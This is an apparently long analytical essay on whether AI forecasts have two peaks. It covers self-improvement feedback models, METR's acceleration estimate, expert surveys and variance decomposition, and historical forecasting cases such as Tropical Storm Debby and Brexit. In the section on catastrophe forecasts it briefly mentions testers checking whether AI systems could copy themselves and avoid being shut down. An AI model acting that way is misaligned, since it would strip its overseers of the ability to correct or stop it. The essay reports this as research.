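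This can produce two peaks even if nobody starts with a two-peaked belief. Suppose a forecaster's view of the elasticity is a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and efficiency can improve at most a millionfold. Ten years later, there is a 64% chance that efficiency has grown less than 10,000-fold, a 27% chance that it has reached the limit, and only a 9% chance that it is somewhere in between.

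But that calculation holds the elasticity fixed, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to change. They think "growth spurts" are likely, in which AI quickly improves one part of the work and progress is then held up by the rest. If training a model involves two equally costly processes and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves. Data, experiments and human judgement could all become bottlenecks.

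*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar condition in a different way. Its model has a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. This number is the boost that a more capable AI gives to research, multiplied by the fraction of that boost that survives testing and other steps on the way to the next model, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Each gain leads to larger gains later if the number is above 1, but its effect fades if the number is below 1.

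The reproduction number can also fall as research advances. In one version of the model, research gets harder as AI nears the limit of the current approach. If the boost stays constant and the number starts at 2.5, it drops below 1 after AI has covered 60% of the distance to that limit. An acceleration can therefore fade partway to the limit. If forecasters don't know where it will fade, they should spread some of their probability across the middle outcomes.

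Looking at one company isn't enough, either. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries, their combined reproduction number is 1.1. Progress can then feed on itself across the industry, even though it couldn't within either laboratory alone.

### Evidence on the strength of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate by multiplying three numbers. The first is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort, which is 1 because they took both to be tripling each year. The second is the effect of efficiency on ability. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. The third is the increase in research productivity from each additional point on the index.

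For the product to exceed 1, each point has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by around 9% since coding agents appeared. That gives a product of about 0.6, which is too low for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they think this percentage has been rising.

I wouldn't put much weight on 0.6 being below 1. The other estimates of algorithmic progress that they list include 2.5-fold a year for the early stage of training large models and tenfold a year for the whole process. If research effort still triples each year, the 2.5-fold estimate raises the threshold to 18% and the tenfold estimate lowers it to 7%, which is less than 9%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors went through several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, found none overwhelming,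 and said they couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It is the source of the estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees. The team tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when other companies' models were included. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

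Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic had commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. That is a reason to be cautious about the estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

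Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI does all the work of building better AI, less than a year away. He allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Speed alone also doesn't show whether the reproduction number in Burtsev's model is above 1. More money or computing can speed up progress without changing that number, and a process that has just passed 1 may look ordinary at first. To tell whether AI research is above 1, METR would need to measure how much each generation of AI helps build the next and how quickly research gets harder.

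Even a self-sustaining acceleration might improve only a narrow set of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that raise economic output. AI could become extremely good at research tasks whose answers a computer can check, while improving much more slowly at tasks such as running a hospital. In that case, the probability distribution for the pace of AI research could have two peaks while the distribution for economic growth over the next decade has only one.

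### Soon or much later

The best-known argument for two peaks in the timing of powerful AI is based on growth in computing. Developers have increased the computing used to train leading models by four or five times a year since 2010, and they can't continue at that rate for long. If a training run costs $1 billion today and the cost triples every year, it will cost $243 billion in five years and $6.6 trillion in eight, or about a fifth of everything the US produces in a year. According to this argument, powerful AI will therefore arrive either soon, while computing is still growing quickly, or much later.

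For example, suppose each tenfold increase in computing has a 20% chance of producing powerful AI, and computing grows 4.5-fold a year for five years, then slows to 1.4-fold. The yearly chance that powerful AI arrives starts at about 14% and drops to about 3% after the slowdown. It has a 52% chance of arriving within five years, 19% of arriving in the following fifteen, and 30% of taking longer.

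The distribution of those numbers has one early peak and a long tail, like the broad timelines that Ord recommends. "Soon or much later" is a fair summary of it, but a second peak would require something that makes arrival more likely again later on, such as a new method that needs much less computing.

The slowdown is uncertain. Algorithmic progress has historically depended on growth in computing, so both could slow together. But more capable AI also brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. The post forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 but still gives a median of three years to artificial general intelligence (AGI). So a person can expect the current pace to be temporary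 and still think it will last long enough to reach AGI.

### Whether there is a plausible middle

The Effective Altruism Forum post on AI and farm animals, which allows for only a slowdown or a radically strange future, is mainly about how large AI's effects will be. It argues that AGI would replace human labour and judgement in every field, as well as speed up technology. Some animal activists expect AI to make cheap meat without animals, but also expect the farm lobby to keep blocking it as it does now. The post argues that current politics is unlikely to survive a technology that can do the jobs of lobbyists and legislators better than people can.

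This is a good objection to forecasts that change one thing and hold everything else fixed. Many "middle" forecasts do this, taking their assumptions about technology from one camp and about society from the other without checking that the two are consistent.

Both camps accept part of the argument. In their joint statement for Asterisk, the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* groups agreed that AI is a normal technology before "strong AGI" and that it wouldn't be one if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Strong AGI here means systems that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well and more cheaply. When AI automates only some tasks, people move to the others, and the remaining work limits total output. Once AI can do every task, people have no other tasks to move to.

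But each of the two kinds of future can include a wide range of outcomes. "AI progress slows down" covers a world where AI stops improving tomorrow and one where it stops just short of replacing everyone, and those worlds could have very different growth rates. The *AI 2027* group added that if AI takes a long time to get from matching people at most jobs to matching them at nearly all jobs, it might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

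Uneven abilities could also make intermediate outcomes more likely. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* argues that AI could become superhuman at mathematics and science without being superhuman at everything else. It adds that by the time AI could permanently disempower humanity, weaker systems would have changed the world and probably made it more resilient. The essay is a short list of opinions with little evidence, but the intermediate future it describes is coherent.

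So the argument that AI outcomes have no middle ground works best for the period after AI can do nearly everything. We can infer much less from it about the decades before that, or about how long they will last.

### Two groups of very good and very bad futures

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that possible futures fall into two groups by value. Under his rule of thumb, Maxipok, people who want to do the most good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom wrote that the concept is most useful if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He argued that they do because extinction is all or nothing, and because many sufficiently good civilisations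 might move towards the best possible path over time.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, states this idea precisely and calls it Dichotomy. Dichotomy is the claim that the difference intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe is very likely to be either close to zero or very high, and that nothing we do can move it outside those two ranges.

If Dichotomy is false, Maxipok can recommend the wrong action. The paper gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable if humanity survives. If survival without the world government has a value of 1, the expected value is 0.99 without it and 0.95 with it. Maxipok still recommends the world government, because the recommendation is based only on the risk of extinction.

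The paper considers three ways to defend Dichotomy. The first is Bostrom's idea that good-enough civilisations converge on something close to the best. Societies above some moral threshold might be pulled towards the ideal, much as a planet's gravity either captures a passing object or lets it escape. But a dictator could learn what is right and not care, or could avoid learning it. Very rich people might run out of selfish uses for their money and spend the rest on their ideals, but those ideals could be wrong and lead them, for example, to build endless temples to their favourite god.

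The second defence is that value has an upper limit. If a hundred billion people living happily around one star is already close to the best possible outcome, most futures in which humanity survives might count as near-best. But badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit, because ten times as many beings in constant agony seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures would then vary enormously in value instead of gathering near zero.

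The third defence is that the best uses of resources are more than a thousand times as valuable as almost all other likely uses, so any future that misses them is worth almost nothing by comparison. The paper takes no position on this claim, but it rejects the argument that the claim is true because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. It rejects this argument because nearly all possible arrangements of matter also aren't cars, yet General Motors makes cars because it is trying to.

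One of two more general objections is that different groups may divide up the future's resources. If the people who would use them best control 30% and everyone else produces little of value, the future gets about 30% of its possible value. That is an intermediate outcome even if the third defence is correct.

The other objection comes from uncertainty about which view is right. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to Dichotomy, with every outcome in the bottom or top 5% of the scale, and a 50% chance to a view on which any value is equally likely. The mixture still has two peaks, but 45% of its probability lies between them, far more than Dichotomy allows. The paper admits that this argument is incomplete, because if the best futures are far better on the views that imply two groups, those views could still dominate the expected value. But the same reasoning would give even more influence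 to still more extreme views, and so on without end.

These objections seem strong enough to reject Dichotomy as a safe assumption, but they have very little bearing on the next few decades. The paper concerns total value over astronomical periods, so a future could have 30% of the possible value whether growth in the 2030s is 2% or 20%. Extinction is an exception, because it could happen within decades and it either happens or doesn't. But outcomes in which people survive can still differ by any amount.

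The paper's discussion of lock-in is more relevant to the near future. Its authors think that some values, institutions or divisions of resources are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. For example, AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, or the first groups to settle other star systems could keep them permanently. As in Arthur's market, early events could determine the outcome. But a great many different constitutions could become permanent, so a permanent outcome need not be either excellent or worthless.

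### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case that AI outcomes within decades do not fall into two separate groups. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, the decision to use those products, and the wider changes in work and law that follow. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen, so even a sudden advance in methods would affect the economy gradually.

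Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity. Factory owners didn't gain much until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades for a related reason. Developers can't let a car learn from millions of crashes the way a chess program learns from millions of games against itself, which it can play in a few hours.

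They also distinguish access to AI from heavy use of it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old and don't show how much people use today's far more capable systems. The distinction still matters, because a company can release a product to a billion people in a day and then wait years for them to reorganise their work around it.

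AI Futures Project replied that the most aggressive adopters, not the most careful ones, will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve an official system, while their doctors use a chatbot on their own. The group cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such surveys can include mundane uses. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both sides became more confident in their views, although their evidence covered the same profession at about the same time.

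A stronger reply is that the most important early users are the AI companies. They face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so slow adoption in hospitals and factories wouldn't hold them back. AI Futures Project also doubts that learning from the real world has to be slow. Some teenagers can drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, which suggests that AI needs so much driving data because it learns inefficiently, and its efficiency could improve. Gradual progress can also be fast, as in the group's progress curves, which have no jumps but get very steep.

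Narayanan has since argued that automating tasks doesn't necessarily speed up progress. Many software teams now let AI write nearly all of their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it's unclear how much users have gained. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks. METR's findings are evidence against extending his argument to AI research, at least at Anthropic, where AI seems to have sped up progress on well-defined tasks. They aren't evidence that the rest of the economy will speed up as much.

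The two sides disagree about whether more capable AI can remove the barriers outside the laboratory. AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligence could, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of those barriers would remain however capable AI became. If they are right, AI research could accelerate sharply while the economy changes over decades, and steady, substantial growth could be the most likely outcome.

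But they wrote in the guide that a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is surprisingly hard to find, because each rests on its own account of how technology changes society. They said that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong", and that recursive self-improvement would make wholesale error more likely. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still called the framework correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement brings a discontinuity.

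A listener who takes both groups seriously should therefore put most of the probability for the next few decades on two broad ranges of economic change, one gradual and one very fast. Whether the probability dips between them depends on how wide the ranges are. Delays in using AI could slow the fast case, and rapid adoption could speed up the gradual one, so the two may well overlap. There is better evidence for a sharp split in what happens inside AI companies than in what happens to everyone else.

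## What experts forecast about AI and what their averages hide

If experts believe that outcomes from AI fall into two groups, their forecasts should have two peaks. Several recent surveys provide data to check this. But two peaks can appear either because experts are split into two camps, each sure of a different future, or because every expert is undecided between the same two futures.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

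Statisticians often measure spread by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. When several people's forecasts are pooled with equal weight, the variance of the result has two parts:

total variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of their means

The first part is each forecaster's own uncertainty, and the second is disagreement between forecasters. In the table, two pairs of people forecast economic growth, and each person's forecast is a bell curve.

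| Forecasters' means | Standard deviation of each | Variance within | Variance between | Total | Chance of growth between 4% and 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 8% | 1 point | 1 | 9 | 10 | 2% |
| 4% and 6% | 3 points | 9 | 1 | 10 | 25% |

Both pairs have an average forecast of 5% and a total variance of 10. But the first pair think that growth near 5% is very unlikely, and the second pair think it's as likely as any other rate.

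A pooled forecast can still have two peaks when a large share of the variance is within individual forecasters. Suppose two people each give a 50% chance to growth near 2% and a 50% chance to growth near 8%. The variance between them is zero because they agree completely, yet their pooled forecast is the same as the first pair's.

The share of variance that comes from disagreement between forecasters is more informative if each person's forecast has a single peak. When two equal camps make bell-curve forecasts, their average has two peaks if the camps' means are more than two standard deviations apart, which is when disagreement makes up more than half of the total variance. A small camp far from everyone else can add a small peak at a lower share. For example, if one forecaster in 20 is four standard deviations from the rest, the average has a second peak, although disagreement makes up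 only 43% of the variance.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average. The researchers had invited 4,866 experts, so those who took part were a small and perhaps unusual minority.

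Everyone read three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not people are using it that way. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or days.

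| Scenario | Economists' average probability | Economists' median forecast of yearly US growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |

When the economists forecast growth without assuming any scenario, their median was 2.5%, almost exactly the probability-weighted average of the three growth rates in the table. The median is also close to the rate they expect in the scenario they think most likely, so it is an outcome they find plausible.

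For 2045 to 2049, their median was again 2.5% overall, and 3.5% in the rapid scenario, where their typical 80% range ran from 1% to 7%. The economy would double in 20 years at 3.5% growth, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. That is a big difference over a lifetime, but far from explosive. At the 30% a year that some researchers have discussed, the economy would double in less than three years. The AI experts' median for the rapid scenario over the same period was higher, at 5.3%, but still only about a third of the 15.4% in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

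The economists explained this mostly by how slowly new technologies have spread in the past. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, adds the views of the fifth of respondents who forecast the fastest growth. They tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles, and some doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure if that happened.

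Karger and colleagues found that about 84% of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 came from uncertainty within each economist, and 16% from disagreement between them. A typical economist's own forecast had a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, while the economists' means had a standard deviation of about 0.6. Even if all the disagreement came from two equal camps, their means would be only 1.2 points apart, and the combined forecast would have two peaks only if they were more than 2.7 points apart. The economists disagreed more about how many people will be working or looking for work in 2050, but disagreement made up only 40% of the variance in those forecasts.

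The three scenarios don't produce two peaks either. Differences between the rapid scenario and the other two account for only 5% of the variance in the 2030 growth forecasts, because the likely growth rates in each scenario overlap so much. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounted for just 0.3% of the variance, while disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1%. This differs from the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 suggestion that people who disagree about growth mainly disagree about how capable AI will become. Some of that 16.1% may still be disagreement about AI capability, since two people can both accept the "rapid" scenario and picture AI systems with quite different abilities.

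This survey may not have been able to detect two peaks even if they existed. Each person gave a low, median and high value for growth, and the researchers fitted a bell curve to those numbers. An economist who expected either 2% or 15%, and nothing in between, would have appeared to have a forecast with one very broad peak. When the researchers pooled the forecasts, they also capped growth at 10% to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the variance. Some experts had forecast growth well above that, and the cap would make any small group that expected 15% or 30% look closer to everyone else than it was. The survey also showed people a chart of past growth while they answered, which may have pulled their forecasts towards past rates.

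The 80% range of 1% to 7% also hides some disagreement. Its ends are the median of the economists' low values and the median of their high values, so a few very high forecasts barely affect it. Pooling their full distributions raises the upper end to 8.4%.

### How big experts think AI will be

Experts disagree more when the question is about AI itself. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. On average over the first three rounds of questions, 49% of the variance in forecasts came from each forecaster's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between forecasters.

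The difference from the economists' growth forecasts probably has a lot to do with the questions. US growth has been fairly steady for decades, so forecasters have a common starting point. They have no such history for questions such as what share of new drug sales will come from drugs discovered by AI. A quarter of the panel's experts expected that share to be 10% or less in 2040, and another quarter expected 50% or more.

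A 51% share is just about enough for two peaks if the experts form two equal camps, but it doesn't show that they do. The median forecast for drug sales was 25%. Experts spread evenly between low and high forecasts could give the same quartiles as two separate clusters.

A question about the size of AI's impact by 2040 is a better test. Experts gave a probability to each level of a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9 ("technology of the millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 experts put, on average, 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10, which leaves about 30% for everything below.

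Averaging people's probabilities for each level would preserve two well-separated peaks if they existed, but this average peaks at level 8 and falls from there to level 10. Among experts who had also answered in 2025, 53% now considered level 8 the most likely, up from 38%. So most experts on this panel don't seem to expect AI to be either a minor technology or a total transformation.

But each level covers a very wide range of outcomes. Electricity changed nearly everything about daily life, and a world with 3% growth and one with 8% might both belong at level 8. The scale also measures only how much AI changes the world, so someone who gives level 10 an 11% chance could be thinking of a world without disease or of human extinction.

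In the same round, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI in 2050", but that date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including it moves the date by which AGI is as likely as not to around 2057. (The panel's shorter forecasts may be too slow as well, since an AI system came close to its median forecast for the end of 2026 on one software test before the survey had even closed.)

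The panel also expects faster growth than the economists did. In June and July 2026, the median expert predicted 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

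The panel's first report originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the experts had been asked to predict what percentage of the panel would pick "rapid", rather than "slow" or "moderate", as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake, and another member, titotal, explained why it matters.

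Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her expected share is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10, or 26%, and her median is 10%. Because the panel's forecasts are scored by squared error, her best answer is 26%, which is higher than her probability of rapid progress and not close to either vote share she expects.

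Now suppose another expert is certain that progress will be hard to classify and that 26% of the panel will call it rapid. He gives the same answer as the first expert, so nobody can tell from their answers that the first expects one of two very different results and the second expects a result in the middle.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, and *Introducing LEAP*, its post launching the panel, now also gives 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The researchers defended the question because they wanted one they could score in 2030, and pointed out that the report's main findings rested on plenty of other evidence. Both points are fair, but at least one superforecaster said he had misread the question, and he's unlikely to be the only one. The 23% therefore probably mixes probabilities with predicted shares, which correcting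 the report can't fully fix. titotal suggested asking people first for their own probability, which is what most readers want to know, and then for a prediction about the panel, which the researchers could score.

Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities, so their 14% doesn't have this problem. But it is the chance that a panel of experts would judge the rapid scenario the best match of the three, which isn't quite the chance that everything in the scenario comes true. The same goes for the slow scenario. Bouchard complained that even this one was ambitious, since it had robots making coffee and unloading dishwashers in some homes by 2030. Someone who expected much less had no slower option.

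### Forecasts of catastrophe

In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

Halfway between these is 6%, which is the right overall figure only for someone who thinks the two scenarios are equally likely and the only possibilities. With the economists' 14% chance of rapid progress, and a 2% risk in every other case, the overall risk would be about 3%, or somewhat higher if moderate progress is more dangerous than slow progress, as one would expect. By the end of 2030 people should have a much better idea of which figure applies, and a government that had planned for 6% might then have to plan for a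 higher or lower risk.

Some groups are much further apart, partly because researchers chose them for their disagreement. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to see whether they could resolve their disagreement. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

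The two groups barely changed their forecasts. By the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, down from 25%, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%, up from 0.10%. One of the most useful questions they found was whether independent testers would discover that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

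The midpoint of the two groups' medians, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%, which is half the first and more than 80 times the second. Other ways of combining the two probabilities give very different answers. The organisers picked people who disagreed, so the two clusters aren't evidence that experts in general fall into two camps.

The groups were closer on some other questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. These outcomes included extinction, a large fall in population and widespread misery. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

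This case also shows that splitting up the variance can make a disagreement that matters greatly for policy look small when the event is rare. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a forecaster who gives it probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). If everyone in each group had given the group's median, the average variance within forecasters would be about 0.081 and the variance between them about 0.010. Disagreement would then make up only 11% of the total, even though one group's probability was more than 160 times the other's.

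People who work on AI safety give higher numbers still. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers from AI safety and other fields concerned with existential risk estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their mean was 34% and their median 25%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people said 70% or more, which helps explain why the mean is so much higher than the median.

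They answered before a summit on existential risk, and people who think the risk is small have less reason to attend one. They also answered a different question from the panel's. Humans could permanently lose power to AI without 10% of them dying, and one respondent put extinction below 10% while seeing a significant chance of disempowerment. So the gap between 34% and the panel's 10% doesn't just measure how much more these people worry, and a number halfway between the two wouldn't be the probability of any particular outcome.

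The distribution of these answers also doesn't show how the possible outcomes are distributed. Before a coin toss, everyone gives heads a 50% chance, so their answers form a single peak even though the coin can land two ways. Likewise, if every expert gave a 25% chance of extinction, they would agree about a future with two very different possible outcomes. Conversely, two clusters of answers, such as 20% and 0.12%, can be two opinions about how likely the same event is.

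To find out whether experts expect a gap in the middle, researchers would have to ask each person how likely every range of outcomes is. For economic growth, that might mean separate probabilities for growth below 4%, from 4% to 10%, from 10% to 20%, and above 20%. They would then have to examine each person's answers before averaging them. The panel's question about the size of AI's impact comes closest to this, and its average shows no gap. Even individual answers would only show what experts believe, and the experts may all be making the same mistake.

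## Past cases in which the middle estimate failed or succeeded

Nobody can check most forecasts about AI yet, but many older disagreements have been settled. A middle position played some part in each of six well-known cases, from a storm track to a video disc. But the records don't always support the usual accounts, and in some cases the supposed middle wasn't a midpoint.

### A storm with two forecast tracks

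In June 2012 Tropical Storm Debby formed in the Gulf of Mexico. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Debby Discussion Number 1* (2012), two American computer models forecast that the storm would move east across Florida, and the rest forecast that it would move west towards Texas. Debby lay between two ridges of high pressure, so a small error in the position or strength of either ridge could send a simulated storm the wrong way.

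The forecasters first chose the western track, toward Texas, rather than one toward Louisiana, roughly halfway between Texas and Florida. The eastward forecast came mainly from an American model called the GFS, and when its operators ran it many times from slightly different starting conditions, more than half of the runs also took the storm west. *Tropical Storm Debby Discussion Number 2* (2012), from the same centre, added that the GFS sent the storm east mainly because it had made it too weak and shallow. Over the next day, the forecasters moved the official track steadily east.

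| Forecast issued (US Central time) | Expected position five days later |
|---|---|
| 23 June, 4 p.m. | 95.0° W, off Texas |
| 23 June, 10 p.m. | 95.2° W, off Texas |
| 24 June, 4 a.m. | 93.5° W, near the Texas–Louisiana border |
| 24 June, 10 a.m. | 91.5° W, in Louisiana |
| 24 June, 4 p.m. | 85.5° W, in the Florida Panhandle |

The forecasters didn't produce the Louisiana forecast by averaging, although it looks like a midpoint. According to *Tropical Storm Debby Discussion Number 5* (2012), they kept a westward turn partly because the previous forecast had one and partly because the European model, which had a strong record, favoured it. But that afternoon, Avila (2012) called the new track a compromise in *Tropical Storm Debby Discussion Number 6*. It lay between the GFS track and a new European run in which Debby wandered around the north-eastern Gulf for three days.

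The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Debby Advisory Number 14* (2012) recorded that Debby came ashore near Steinhatchee, Florida, on 26 June. By the next afternoon it was in the Atlantic. The first official forecast for that time was about 900 miles too far west, and the compromise was about 400 miles too far west. The compromise did worse than the eastward forecast but much better than the westward one.

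Models whose tracks fell in between had similar results. *A look at operational and experimental global deterministic and ensemble forecasts* (Szoke and Benjamin, 2012) compared several of them with the GFS, which did best overall. The in-between models forecast heavy rain in or near Florida, where more than 20 inches fell in places. The European model forecast too little rain there and a large amount in south-east Texas.

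The largest errors came from choosing the wrong side. Cangialosi and Franklin (2013), in *2012 National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, give an average error of 525 miles for forecasts of Debby's position three days ahead, more than triple the long-term average. A simple baseline that uses a storm's current motion and the typical behaviour of past storms, but no data on the day's weather, missed by 326 miles. The 525-mile average covers four forecasts, all made before the compromise.

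There is only weak evidence that Tropical Storm Debby had to go one way or the other and that a middle track was improbable. Colby (2014), in *NCEP Global Ensemble System Forecasts for Tropical Storm Debby, 2012*, sorted 20 runs of the American model into storms that moved west, north and east. In one set of runs from the evening of 23 June, most of the storms lingered in the Gulf. Colby also found that the stronger storms in the American runs tended to turn east and the weaker ones west, roughly the reverse of the forecasters' reason for distrusting the eastward track.

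The public map was arguably a bigger problem than the track. The centre draws a cone around its forecast, wide enough at each point to contain two thirds of its errors from the previous five years, so the cone doesn't widen when the models disagree. The cone from the evening of 23 June left out Florida, although a good model had the storm going there. Two cones would have given Floridians more information than one. The centre did extend storm warnings along parts of the Florida coast the next day, because the winds were spreading east.

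### The Bank of England's average Brexit

A 2019 economic forecast is a closer example of a middle that couldn't last. The United Kingdom was due to leave the European Union that October, with an agreement or without one ("no deal"). ITV News' *Bank of England predicts one in three chance of recession* (2019) reported on 1 August that betting markets put the chance of no deal at around 35% and rising.

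The Bank of England bases its forecasts on government policy, so *Prospects for inflation* (2019) left out a no-deal Brexit and assumed a smooth transition to the average of a range of possible trading relationships. But the forecasts also used market prices for the pound and interest rates, and traders had allowed for the possibility of no deal when they set those prices.

In an invented example that ignores interest and risk, the pound would be worth $1.30 after a deal and $1.05 after no deal. If traders see a 35% chance of no deal, they will pay about $1.21. That is a sensible price today, but the pound won't stay there once people know the outcome. A forecast that assumes a deal should use $1.30.

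Using the lower price of the pound raised the forecasts for both growth and inflation, because a cheap pound helps exporters and makes imports more expensive. The Bank of England's *The economic outlook* later acknowledged that the risk of no deal had pushed up its earlier projections for both. Robinson and Prihoda, reporting for the news service MNI, wrote that the mismatch gave the forecasts "an air of unreality". The Bank had also published some figures that assumed a higher pound and higher interest rates, which BNN Bloomberg reported showed much slower inflation.

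Each average was defensible on its own. The trade assumption averaged over several possible agreements, and the exchange rate averaged over agreement and no agreement. Together, they described a country that had left smoothly but whose currency still reflected the fear that it wouldn't. The Bank also assumed that uncertainty would fade over the second half of the forecast period, which would have removed the reason for the weak pound.

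By November the government had negotiated a deal, and the pound had risen about 4% in three months as no deal looked less likely. At the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report Press Conference* (2019), Governor Mark Carney explained that the forecasts now assumed that specific deal instead of a stylised one. The UK left the EU with an agreement in January 2020. The pandemic then disrupted the economy so badly that nobody can fairly say whether the August forecasts for the following years were more accurate than forecasts that consistently assumed a deal, or no deal, would have been.

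The August forecasts were not useful to anyone who had to prepare. An importer deciding whether to stockpile parts needed one forecast for a deal and another for no deal, with some idea of the odds. The Bank's own decision was easier. Its committee voted unanimously to leave interest rates at 0.75% and could change them at its next meeting, so the muddled central forecast probably did little harm there.

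### A flood forecast below the levees

In February 1997 the US National Weather Service forecast that the Red River at Grand Forks, North Dakota, would rise that spring to 47.5 feet if no more snow or rain fell, and to 49 feet with normal weather. In April the river rose to just over 54 feet, went over the levees and flooded most of the city.

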